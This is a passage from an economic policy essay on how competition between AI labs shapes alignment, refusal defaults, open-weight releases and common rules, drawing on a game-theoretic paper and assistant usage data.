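Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* whether competition can make companies serve users whose interests they do not share. In one of their examples, a drug company supplies doctors with an assistant and wants it to recommend the company's own drugs. A simple case with two such companies shows how competition can help. Both value good treatment, u, but when a doctor prescribes the first company's drug, the first gains b and the second loses b, so their payoffs are u + b and u − b.

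1. Either company could offer completely honest advice, and the doctor would then get the best treatment available.
2. If the market has settled, neither gains by doing this. So u + b is at least as high now as it would be under honest advice, and so is u − b.
3. Adding the two gives 2u, because b cancels. The doctor must therefore already be getting advice as good as honest advice.

Collina and colleagues extend this to many users with different aims. The result still holds if companies can tailor their assistants to each user and if the companies' biases offset one another in roughly this way. In a test based on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies, the biases offset one another approximately, and more closely as they added companies. When each company must offer everyone the same assistant, it may withhold information from all users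 to stop some of them acting on it, and the market can end up giving nobody useful information. A lab faces a similar choice when it can't tell a tester from an intruder.

In this work, an "aligned" assistant serves the user, regardless of the effect on anyone outside the conversation. That user could be a man who wants to turn his neighbour's photograph into a fake nude, and the theorem guarantees that he will get what he wants if even one company does not object. The guarantee fails if every company loses when he succeeds, because no combination of their interests then matches his. The theorem is a mathematical version of the claim that someone will always supply a permissive assistant, and it depends on at least some sellers being indifferent to the harm.

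The model also gives some support for sorting users. A new user with unusual aims can make the results worse for existing users if they all share one assistant, but not if assistants are tailored. A lab that checks who its customers are can therefore give a verified tester more help without loosening its limits for everyone else.

Mobile app data offer some evidence about how often new assistants take users from old ones. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, in *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, tracked seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. After each of 15 major launches, total daily users rose, by 13.7 per cent on average within 30 days. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude's daily users doubled and ChatGPT's also increased. ChatGPT's market share fell from 89 to about 79 per cent over the period, but its daily users more than tripled.

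The launches may not have caused this growth. The market was growing by roughly 4 per cent a month anyway, and many launches came so close together that the same new users could count towards several of them. All seven assistants were also general products, so the data can't show what happens when a specialist in erotica or uncensored answers arrives. The data do suggest that a lab in a growing market can lose share without losing customers, which weakens the pressure to copy a less restricted rival. That pressure could increase when growth slows.

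If permissive newcomers mainly attract new users, their effect on harm is partly separate from any lab's refusal. People who never took a request to the strict lab are not part of Q, so any harm they do with the new seller's assistant is additional, and the strict lab could not have prevented it by refusing.

Pressure from rivals to loosen restrictions doesn't make anyone less safe if it only reduces over-refusal. It is worrying if it leads a lab to relax its limits on serious harm, but very few paying customers want that.

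### Defaults, weights and common rules

A lab faces this question in at least three decisions, and a permissive rival matters more in some than in others.

Defaults are easiest to get right for a model that runs on the lab's own computers, because the lab can set them separately for each kind of request, watch what happens and change them. Where substitutes are close and harm is small, as with erotica for adults or rude satire, availability elsewhere is a good reason to permit more, although the lab may still decline because of its brand or values. Where a rival's service would do more harm, supplying one with better safeguards can reduce total harm. In the opening example with h' = 2, refusing leads to 120 units of harm and supplying leads to 100. But a well-known lab that offers something new also attracts people who would never have looked for it. If this adds more than 20 uses, at one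 unit of harm each, supplying causes more harm than refusing.

Releasing a model's weights is harder to justify by pointing at rivals, because the lab cannot reverse the decision and becomes the supplier that makes other labs' refusals less effective. If an equally able model is already available to download, one more adds little. If the new model is five months ahead and someone else would have released its equal by the end of that time, the release brings the harm forward by five months. At 100 harmful uses a month, that is 500 uses that would otherwise have been impossible or would have required a weaker model. The likelihood of a later release by someone else therefore limits the extra harm but does not remove it. The lab has to weigh that harm against what five months of earlier access are worth to researchers, small companies and people who want privacy.

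Supporting common rules makes most sense where one lab's refusal achieves least. A rule that binds every serious supplier lowers d directly, and a careful lab does not lose business for being careful. Competing companies that privately agree to withhold a product may break competition law, so such rules usually have to come from governments. The rules can also push users towards sellers who ignore them. Suppose a rule halves d from 0.6 to 0.3, but the remaining sellers are so careless that h' rises from 1 to 1.8. Displaced harm then falls only from 60 units to 54. Reducing it much further requires enforcement against those sellers or the companies that serve them. Rules that are expensive to follow also protect the largest labs from competition, which is easier to accept when the rules restrict help with serious crime than when they restrict erotica.

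Military use is a good candidate for a rule that binds every supplier. Anthropic tried to keep two limits through its own contract and lost the customer. The department's other suppliers have agreed to allow lawful uses. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would therefore apply under all of their contracts, and the department could not avoid it by changing vendors.
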